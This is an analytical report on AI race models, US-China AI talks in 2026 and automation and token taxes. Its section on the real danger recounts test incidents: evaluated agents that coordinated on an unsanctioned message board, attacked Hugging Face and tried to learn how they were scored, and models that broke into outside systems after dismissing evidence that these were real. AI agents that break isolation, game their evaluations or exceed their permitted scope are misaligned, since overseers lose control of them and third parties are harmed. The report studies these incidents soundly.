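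Suppose V = 30, S = 10%, π = 90%, D = 200 and I = 10. The leader invests 10 and expects to gain 24.3 from the technology and lose 20 from a possible disaster, so L is −5.7. The follower expects to gain 2.7 and lose 20, so F is −17.3. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy than let the other do it.

Tan calls the range of values of V where this happens the "suicide region." It exists because the expected cost of a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better than going second whenever V is above

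I / ((1 − 2S)π)

and D does not appear in this formula. A planner who cared equally about both states would add their payoffs together, count the cost of a disaster twice, and wait until V reached

(I + 2(1 − π)D) / π

| Cost of a disaster to each state | V above which leading beats following | V above which leading beats no deployment | V above which a joint planner would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
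| 100 | 13.9 | 24.7 | 33.3 |
| 200 | 13.9 | 37.0 | 55.6 |
| 400 | 13.9 | 61.7 | 100 |

A worse disaster makes the planner more patient but leaves the competitive threshold at 13.9. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back can preserve the peace, so the prospect of greater destruction gives it more reason to wait.

The probability of a disaster matters to the competing states because the leader gets its prize only if the technology is safe. If π fell from 90% to 50%, the competitive threshold would rise from 13.9 to 25, which is still far too low from the planner's point of view.

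A state's confidence in its own safety work can make the race worse. If a state believes that its own AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, then with D = 200, going first seems to reduce the expected harm from a disaster by 20, twice the cost of investing. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium." It grows with D, so the state most afraid of a disaster may be the most eager to deploy. Both states can reason this way, although they cannot both have the safer system.

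Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a related result for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the market exceeds a critical size, the companies race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts spending toward speed and makes a disaster more likely. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, officials might similarly tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

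### What if the rival might wait?

Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that if one state waits, its rival will deploy. Tan's result depends largely on this assumption. In the example with V = 30, a state that expects its rival to wait should wait too, because waiting yields 0 and deploying yields −5.7.

A state that is unsure whether its rival will deploy faces the same choice as a player in a stag hunt. Waiting yields 0 if the rival also waits and −17.3 if the rival deploys, so waiting is better if the rival is at least 67% likely to wait. If the cost of a disaster doubles to 400, leading yields −25.7 and following yields −37.3, and waiting is better if the rival is at least 31% likely to wait. The leader's advantage over the follower is unchanged, but both states gain much more if neither deploys. A worse disaster can therefore make restraint easier, provided that each government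 thinks the other might also wait.

Tan's result also depends on the follower getting almost nothing. If the follower got 40% of the value, the competitive threshold in the example with D = 200 would rise from 13.9 to 55.6, the same as the planner's. A 40% share is large but plausible for ordinary deployment, because latecomers can buy or copy much of what the leader uses. The suicide region is a more convincing description of a contest for AGI that would give one state lasting dominance than of a race to automate offices.

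### A race in which rivals can slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh replace the single decision to deploy with a speed that each of two firms can change at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of all its past development, and the frontier is the capability of the leading firm.

The model also represents progress in safety research and institutions, as a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens if it has not happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing the frontier at speed g, so that it never rises above the threshold.

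If the frontier is already too high, a pause does not remove the danger at once. The firms still face it until safety catches up.

A firm that develops at full speed raises its own profit at a yearly rate α and lowers its rival's at a yearly rate β. Each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β a year if both race and at g(α − β) if both pace. If α is 10%, β is 6% and g is 0.5, profits grow by 4% a year when both race and 2% when both pace.

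In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If both firms start exactly at the threshold and the discount rate is r, each course is worth the following multiple of a firm's current annual profit.

Both pace: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Both race: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Joint pacing is at least as good as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

In the example, this is 0.5 × 4%, or 2% a year. Racing adds two percentage points to annual growth, so it is worth accepting a chance of up to 2% a year of losing everything. That is a large risk, because at 2% a year the chance of a disaster within ten years is 18%.

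### Preferring restraint is not enough

The inequality shows which outcome both firms would prefer if they moved together, but not whether either firm would choose to pace. Suppose the hazard rate is 3%, the discount rate is 6%, and each firm must choose one speed and keep it forever. The table shows what a firm's future profits would be worth, in years of its current profit.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
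|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 25 | 10 |
| **Firm races** | 50 | 20 |

The rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma. The shared danger doesn't deter a firm from racing while its rival holds back, because the firm gains enough from its rival to make up for the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms can avoid racing because each sees the other's capability immediately and can respond, as in the repeated games discussed earlier. If one firm starts to race, the other does too. The first firm then gets 20 instead of 50, so it does better to keep pacing and get 25.

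Whether this works depends on the hazard rate. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions, and the last column uses the example's numbers.

| Hazard rate | What can be an equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 2% a year |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing | 2% to 5% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 5% a year |

Below 2%, the firms value the extra growth more than the safety. Even a firm whose rival promised to pace forever would race.

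From 2% to 5%, the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. A firm will pace if it expects its rival to pace too. If it expects its rival to race regardless, it will also race, because by slowing down it would lose its lead and gain only a short period of safety.

Above 5%, a firm that is ahead will slow down even if its rival never does. While the rival catches up, the leader controls the frontier and can keep it at the safety threshold. The safe years are worth more to the leader than the ground it loses, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

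These regions apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' present capabilities and the state of safety. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with an "effective hazard," the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the rising hazard.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs would fall from 2% and 5% to 1% and 2.5%, because the firms would give up less growth by moving only as fast as safety research. Larger economic gains make pacing harder. If α and β both doubled, the cutoffs would double too, as long as the firms still discounted the future heavily enough. Rivals who expect AI to transform their economies may therefore accept dangers that they would refuse for a small improvement.

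Firms can also get too far past the safety threshold to be willing to pause. In the example with a 3% hazard, two firms that are level with each other will pause if they are less than about 2.5 years of full-speed development above the threshold. At that distance, safety would need five years to catch up. If the firms are any further above the threshold, they would lose so much growth and face so much danger while waiting that they prefer to keep racing.

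### Progress that the rival cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment.

The table shows, for the same example, how long a firm can hide its capabilities before the lead it could build in secret makes breaking a pacing agreement worthwhile.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
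|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 2.1% | 10 months |
| 2.5% | 4.3 years |
| 3% | 9.1 years |
| 5% or more | Any length |

At a hazard just above 2%, the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, so even a small secret gain can tempt them to race. At 3%, they can tolerate a long delay in disclosure. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is just large enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium, however long the delay, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

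This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information can increase the danger. The results differ because teams in their model choose a level of safety once, so a team that sees a close rival can only cut corners to beat it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting, so each can reward the other's restraint and respond to a breach.

Learning sooner that a rival has stopped does not always help firms slow down. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop. Each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops, and if the rival does stop, the firm finds out only after a random delay. A firm can stop without waiting for its rival, or it can keep racing until it has proof that the rival has stopped. Quicker news makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also shortens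 the wait for proof, which makes waiting more attractive too.

In the numerical example, racing is extremely dangerous, with a 63% chance of disaster within a year if time is measured in years. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of a stop takes three years on average to arrive, the firms can still stop together, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. If it takes one year, each firm prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops and disaster is certain in the end. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when the delay is shorter than about seven months. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if the rivals barely trust each other.

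### Why the models disagree

Tan concludes that a larger disaster does not slow the race, while Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a large enough danger can stop it. They start from different assumptions.

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|
| What each side chooses | When to deploy | How fast to develop, at every moment |
| Can a leader pause and resume? | No, deployment ends the game | Yes |
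| Who suffers a disaster? | Both states, by the same fixed amount | Both firms, which lose all future profits |
| What does each side know? | It expects its rival to deploy if it waits | It sees its rival's capability, at once or after a lag |

Whether rivals slow down depends most on whether one state can reduce the danger by pausing. In Tan's model, a state that holds back does not make the world safer, because its rival deploys instead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger until its rival catches up, and the rival may then slow down too.

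Deploying AI across an economy looks more like choosing a speed than making a single launch. A government can approve AI for hospitals this year and for power grids later, and it can suspend a system that fails. But some steps are hard to undo. A bank that has dismissed the staff who checked its payments can't quickly stop using AI.

Fudenberg and Koh's account also fits deployment badly in assuming that only the most advanced capability creates danger, so that the leader alone can remove it. Suppose instead that each country's careless use of AI adds 1.5 percentage points to a shared yearly hazard, for a total of 3%. If one country made its use completely safe, the hazard would only fall to 1.5%. A country would then gain less from slowing down alone and depend more on its rival's response.

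The models also leave out harm to anyone other than the competitors. Tan's joint planner counts only the two competitors' losses. In the example with D = 200, a planner who also counted losses of 800 in the rest of the world would wait until V reached 144 instead of 55.6. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits, but note that firms that cared about harm to society would find pacing easier.

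Fudenberg and Koh model firms, and say only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government has more reason than a company to fear a disaster, because it has to answer for its citizens' lives as well as its income, so it may be willing to slow down at a lower hazard. But it may also care more about its rank among rivals, and it controls the speed of its country's firms only indirectly.

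The two cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart, so they are closer together when one side's progress takes little from the other. If α were 5% and β only 1%, the cutoffs would be 2% and 2.5%, and mutual suspicion could keep the race going only within a narrow range of danger. Countries that gain from each other's cheaper goods may be closer to this case than two companies selling the same chatbot.

People may not respond to danger as these models assume. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, raising an already high risk did not make participants noticeably more careful. A participant's unsafe choices could cause a setback only for that participant, and only after winning or tying the race. In theory, a private risk like this should deter people more than a shared one, because a player can avoid it by being careful. The result is a reason to doubt that greater danger would automatically slow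 a race, but the experiment did not test a danger that both players shared.

### How large is the real danger?

Nobody has measured the hazard rate of AI. Fudenberg and Koh assume both firms know it, while Tan accepts that neither the damage a disaster would do nor the chance of avoiding one can be observed in practice.

A government can learn little about the hazard from a short period without a disaster. The chance of getting through two years safely would be 98% if the true hazard were 1% a year, and still 90% if it were 5%. In the example, a 1% hazard permits only racing, while anything above 5% permits only pacing. A government could not tell from two safe years which side of those cutoffs it was on.

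The best recent evidence comes from accidents during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how the evaluation scored them.

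Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

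These incidents show that leading companies do not fully control their agents, but not how likely a disaster is. The testers had asked the agents to attack computer systems, which most businesses would never do, and none of the break-ins came close to ending an industry. The number of incidents also depends on how many tests companies run and how much they disclose. Calculating a hazard rate would require knowing how often such failures happen in ordinary use and how often one would grow into a catastrophe.

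The model of hidden capabilities assumes that a system creates danger only after its developer deploys it. The incidents count against this assumption, because the harm came during testing. A government that watched only the systems its rival had released could therefore miss part of the danger as well as part of the progress.

Tan predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot," would not stop a race unless it led governments to change what the winner and loser receive. The summer's incidents are a weak test of this prediction because they did little lasting damage. Some company leaders have since called for pacing, but METR found in November that AI's abilities were improving rapidly.

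In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a warning could have more effect, but only if it persuaded both sides that the hazard was above the lower cutoff. Suppose one government believes the hazard is 4% a year and the other believes it is 1%. With the numbers used above, the worried government values joint pacing at 25 and joint racing at about 17, so it wants an agreement. The other values joint racing at 33 and will not keep an agreement. Whether the two slow down then depends on the less worried government, even if its estimate is wrong.

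## What have the two governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. They have not agreed to develop or deploy AI more slowly. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026. Some outcomes were announced by both governments and others were described by only one, and the two are easy to confuse.

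| Meeting in 2026 | Both governments announced | Only the US side reported | Discussed without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 14–15 | Nothing specific on AI | That the leaders talked about AI guardrails | Working together on guardrails |
| Washington, September 24–25 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | That both sides will call AI "super intelligence" | Xi's call for safeguards |
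| Shenzhen, November 19 | No joint text on AI | That humans should take part in military decisions, and that some "minimum guardrails" would be good | Xi's call for safety coordination |

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

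### Beijing in May

Trump's visit to Beijing was the first by a US president since 2017. On the flight home he told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Asked which guardrails he meant, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reports that the two leaders signed no AI framework.

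The formal results were mostly about trade and the general relationship. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and a return visit by Xi in the fall. The governments also set up a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and predicted that later meetings would manage tensions without settling the main conflicts.

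Specialists disagreed about what the Beijing summit meant for AI. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum hosted by Stanford University, American and other experts examined the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful, crediting the summit with moving AI into a more practical framework for talks between the two governments, a view that the September summit partly supported.

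### Washington in September

A week before Xi's visit, each country still saw the other as the obstacle to AI safety, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026). Officials from both sides nevertheless discussed AI during trade talks just before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) calls this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although the Geneva meeting came two years earlier.

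On the morning of September 24, Trump seemed to rule out any result. He wrote that AI would be a big topic, but added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and "That is China's position also," according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's remarks that day do not support Trump's claim about China's position. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to manage AI and to keep it "always under human control," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

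The two governments then published nearly matching statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits," with the next exchange "by November 2026." China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for the same purpose, with the next exchange "in November 2026." Each statement also announced a channel for incidents. This is the two governments' firmest agreement on AI in 2026, because each confirmed it separately.

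The names differ because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" as a term for the whole technology, not only for AI far beyond human ability. The White House said both sides had agreed to the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and the State Council kept writing "AI." The two names are harmless while the governments are only talking, but they could cause confusion if officials had to decide which systems an agreement covers.

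Nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough to report through the incident channel or what one government would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Eight weeks after the summit, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that officials had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Some people have nonetheless compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

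The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these working-level arrangements as an attempt to make the calmer relationship last, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A lasting relationship would help any later agreement on AI, since an agreement that depends on two leaders' friendship may end when either leaves office.

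### Shenzhen in November

In New York on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American plans for the dialogue. He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and discuss how to keep human judgment in command of AI. At the same event, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for careful management of differences, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

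Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterward, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He added that the two leaders had not defined "minimum."

This wording is unconfirmed. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and its quotations seem to have been translated out of English and back. It quotes Trump as saying that China had "limitless demand" for American crops and that trade had been "very unbalanced." *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), which was reported from Shenzhen, quotes the same remarks as "insatiable appetite" and "very lopsided." Trump may well have said something favorable about guardrails, as he did in May, but the exact phrase is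 not reliable evidence of an agreement. Even if it is accurate, an undefined guardrail does not oblige either government to do anything.

The statement about military decisions has a better source. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in such decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives only the American account. That account is plausible because Xi had accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons in 2024 and often speaks of human control.

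Its scope is unclear, however. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions." The first wording would require a person to approve each shot by a system that defends a ship against missiles, while the second would probably let the system fire by itself. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding also does not directly affect the use of AI in banks or factories.

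### Did the dialogue meet?

The talks planned for November were still pending on November 17. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. No public sign of a separate session had appeared by early December.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Besides AI, they urgently need to discuss trade, because their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027 and they have not finished an agreement to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each country's goods.

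### Human control and American leadership

Xi has asked for more cooperation on safety at each of the last two meetings. In Shenzhen, he urged the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's government has also called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

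Trump opposes global rules that could restrain AI, and warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In September he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

These positions are closer in practice than they sound. Xi has named no limit on what Chinese companies may build or sell, and China could keep AI "under human control" while putting it into every factory in the country. Trump can accept a warning channel without regulating anyone. This is probably why the two governments could agree on the channel and on little else.

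Each government's position also suits its place in the race. The United States has far more computing power, so a shared limit on the most advanced systems would hold it back more than it would China. Xi may be sincere, but his appeals are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together." American companies face a similar conflict. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's development that month, and wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on Americans "should justify recklessness."

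### What each side did at the same time

Both governments kept competing while they talked. Around the May summit, the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms over satellite images that had helped Iran attack American forces. In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

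The US government has both loosened and tightened Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Shortly before the leaders met in May, it cleared about ten Chinese technology companies to buy Nvidia's H200, but the deliveries stalled. In November Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. The US government announced its new limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

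In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by putting export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The White House was still trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels" in September 2026. According to Roytburg, China has also been courting other countries with open AI models. This could win it customers that American companies want.

Bessent insisted competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. But in the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to prevent accidents and still intends to race. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip restrictions, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to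 test the friendlier relationship.

### The United Nations and China's proposed organization

International bodies include more countries but have little power over either rival. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The dialogue lets governments and other groups exchange views, and the panel assesses evidence, but neither can order a country to change its policy.

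The UN Security Council heard from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face on September 23, 2026. The Council can impose binding obligations, but the United States and China are both permanent members, so either can veto a resolution that would restrain it.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share AI with other countries, especially developing ones. The original proposal named no founding members and described no power to punish a country that deployed AI recklessly. If the organization spread AI, it could narrow the gap between leaders and followers, which would make the race less valuable to win. It could also bring Chinese suppliers more customers, so American officials have reason to see it as part of the competition.

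### What an incident channel can do about economic racing

The two governments have no agreement on the pace of deployment, job losses or AI taxation. Their dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The dialogue can therefore affect the economic race only indirectly.

The most obvious use of the channel is to prevent a mistaken response to an accident. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese port's computers, Chinese officials might suspect an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt warning, with technical details that help the port remove the agents, could stop the dispute from growing. The channel would serve this purpose even if both countries kept deploying AI as fast as they could.

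Warnings could also change what a government believes about the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a government that thought a disaster very unlikely would prefer to race, but reports of serious incidents might lead it to prefer an agreement in which both sides pace themselves. Rivals who learn about each other's accidents may therefore both come to want restraint.

That depends on honest reports, and both governments have reasons to withhold them. An alert may reveal what a country's best models can do, embarrass its companies or give foreign customers a reason to leave. Nothing announced so far lets either side check whether the other is reporting everything, so a long silence could mean that there have been no serious incidents or that a government is hiding them.

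The planned exchange on testing may affect the race more than the channel does. If each country adopted the other's better tests, safety work would advance faster in both. In the same model, faster safety work makes joint pacing worthwhile at a lower level of danger. Neither country would have to give up much, although a rival can also learn from a detailed test how to build a better AI model.

Most of the harm from economic racing involves no incident to report. For example, a bank may replace 1,000 clerks with software that works perfectly, or a province may subsidize a data center it does not need. A warning channel would not change governments' incentive to let this continue, because a country that restrained automation on its own could still lose business to its rival.

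The dialogue could cover more topics than the channel, because "risks and benefits" is broad enough to include unemployment or the taxes that AI companies pay. The topics Bessent listed in November were testing, human control and serious incidents.

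## Which arrangements could restrain both states?

The dialogue between the United States and China does not change either government's reasons for racing. Economists, company leaders and safety researchers have proposed arrangements that would change them, mostly by reducing the gains from going first or the losses from coming second.

### A tax on automation

In the layoff-trap model, firms automate too much because each bears only part of the spending that its layoffs take out of the market. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose an automation tax that charges the firm for the rest. With N firms and a loss of ℓ in spending per automated task, the rate is

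ℓ(1 − 1/N)

In the earlier two-firm example, ℓ was 0.35 of the wage, so the firm would owe a tax of 0.175 of the wage, or $8,750 for a clerk's job that paid $50,000. Each firm would then automate 35% of its tasks, the level that maximizes their joint profit, instead of 52.5%. With very many firms, the tax rises to $17,500 because each firm bears almost none of the loss.

The table applies the model's formulas for other policies to the same two firms.

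| Policy | Tasks the firms automate | Level that maximizes joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 52.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 52.5% | 35% |
| Workers receive 20% of profits | 51.6% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises recovered wages from 30% to 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Automation tax | 35% | 35% |

A basic income goes to everyone, employed or not, so dismissing one more clerk costs the firm as much in lost sales as before. A tax on profits takes the same share however much the firm automates, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining does reduce the lost spending, shrinking the gap from 17.5 percentage points to 10, but the gap closes only if dismissed workers recover all their former pay.

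Firms would probably fight the tax. For every $1 million of wages, each of the two firms gains $46,000 a year from automating without a tax. With the tax, each gains $61,000 but owes all of it to the government. An equal rebate to each firm would restore the $61,000, but the dismissed workers would get none of the revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend it on retraining them. If the retraining succeeded, ℓ would fall and the tax could too.

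The main practical problem is measuring automation. A tax office can tell that a firm dismissed ten clerks and bought software, because it can demand payroll and purchasing records that competitors never see. It cannot easily tax a new firm that never hired clerks. The tax rate need not be exact, because the lost profit grows with the square of the gap. A tax that closed half the gap would remove three quarters of the loss. A more serious objection is that the rate is set to protect firms' joint profits, without counting what buyers gain when automation lowers prices. If dismissed workers found better jobs, the best policy in the model would be a subsidy instead of a tax.

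### Moving the work abroad

If the United States taxed the invoice firm from the first section $17,500 a year for each of its ten former clerks' jobs, the firm would owe $175,000 a year, or $1.75 per invoice. It would still keep its software, because the software and the tax together cost $375,000 and the clerks cost $500,000. But it would have to charge $10.75 per invoice while a foreign competitor charged $9. The tax would bring back no clerks and might send the two supervisors' jobs abroad. It would save jobs only where replacing a worker saves the firm less than $17,500 a year.

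A border adjustment could remove the foreign competitor's advantage. The European Union applies one to carbon. Since January 2026, companies that import steel, cement and a few other products have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them, at about the price European producers pay. They can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. Under an equivalent rule for automation, an American customer would owe $1.75 on each invoice that software processed abroad, and an American firm would get $1.75 back on each invoice it processed for a foreign customer. If China introduced the same tax, the American charge on Chinese work would fall to zero, so China would have a reason to adopt the tax and keep the revenue.

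Software makes this much harder. An inspector can visit the mill that made a shipment of steel, but a processed invoice arrives as a file, and the foreign firm can say that clerks did the work. Physical goods are no easier to assess, because a customs officer would have to know how far software had replaced people in a carmaker's design, purchasing and bookkeeping. European officials use standard values when an importer lacks emissions data. A tax office could likewise assume that software had processed every foreign invoice, but it would then overcharge firms that still employ clerks, many of them in poor countries.

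### Taxing the use of AI

AI companies already measure and bill for use, so several proposals would tax use instead. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. At a rate of 10%, a customer billed $100 would pay $10 in tax. The money would go to the customer's country, as with most sales taxes on imports. A company therefore could not avoid the tax by moving its servers, and no separate border adjustment would be needed.

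A provider might report fewer tokens than it sold, or hide the ones a model uses while it reasons. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check the counts. Where that fails, officials would charge a standard amount for the type of model. As a last resort, the law would require the provider to show auditors how the model produced its answers. Researchers have not yet worked out how to do the first two. A bigger gap is that a factory can download an open model and run it on its own computers without buying any tokens. This gap would be especially large in China, which prefers open models. To address it, Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips through an international registry.

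*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) cites the blogger Dave Friedman's objection that providers decide what counts as a token and that the price per token has fallen about 200-fold a year. A fixed charge per token would soon be either ruinous or trivial. Charging a percentage of the bill, as Irwin and colleagues propose, avoids most of this problem.

But their tax would do little about layoffs, because it exempts AI that one business buys from another. The invoice firm would pay no tax on the software that replaced its clerks, while a student would pay it on a chatbot subscription. If governments dropped the exemption, the tax would fall equally on software that replaces clerks and software that catches their mistakes. Token taxes are better suited to raising money for dismissed workers than to slowing automation.

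American politicians are already proposing AI taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would start a public wealth fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares. It also describes a Virginia tax on data centers' electricity that appears to be the first of its kind in the country. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass a tax by simple majority, whereas most other AI rules need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. They also warn that companies may locate wherever the tax is lowest, and that officials would struggle to define AI use, because the electricity that runs a search engine, for example, also produces data that companies use to train models.

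### Would the tax base leave?

To test the fear of flight, Wossnig simulated a country that imports its AI, such as the United Kingdom. The simulated economy has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and a foreign AI owner. Once automation is well advanced, the owner collects about 13% of the country's output in licence fees. Ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing from these fees, because firms deduct them as a cost.

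A 10% levy on the value of AI used in the country raised revenue equal to about 3.7% of output. When Wossnig reduced the share of computing done domestically from 100% to 20%, the revenue did not change, largely because the levy by definition ignores where the servers are. A tax on American providers would be easier to avoid, since customers could switch to foreign models.

In a second test, the AI owner supplied less as the levy rose. Revenue was 5% to 25% lower than it would have been without this response, but it kept rising up to a rate of 40%. Output fell sharply, to about 78% of its untaxed level. Wossnig capped the yearly damage to keep the long-run result credible, so the simulation cannot rule out that revenue would fall at some higher rate.

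These tests varied the location of servers and the supply of AI, but not the location of customers. If an American bank sent its paperwork to a firm in another country, the AI use would move there too. The simulation is a good argument for taxing AI where people use it, but it does not show that a country could tax the AI its exporters use without those firms losing orders. It also assumes that AI owners will earn large, lasting profits, though most do not yet earn them.

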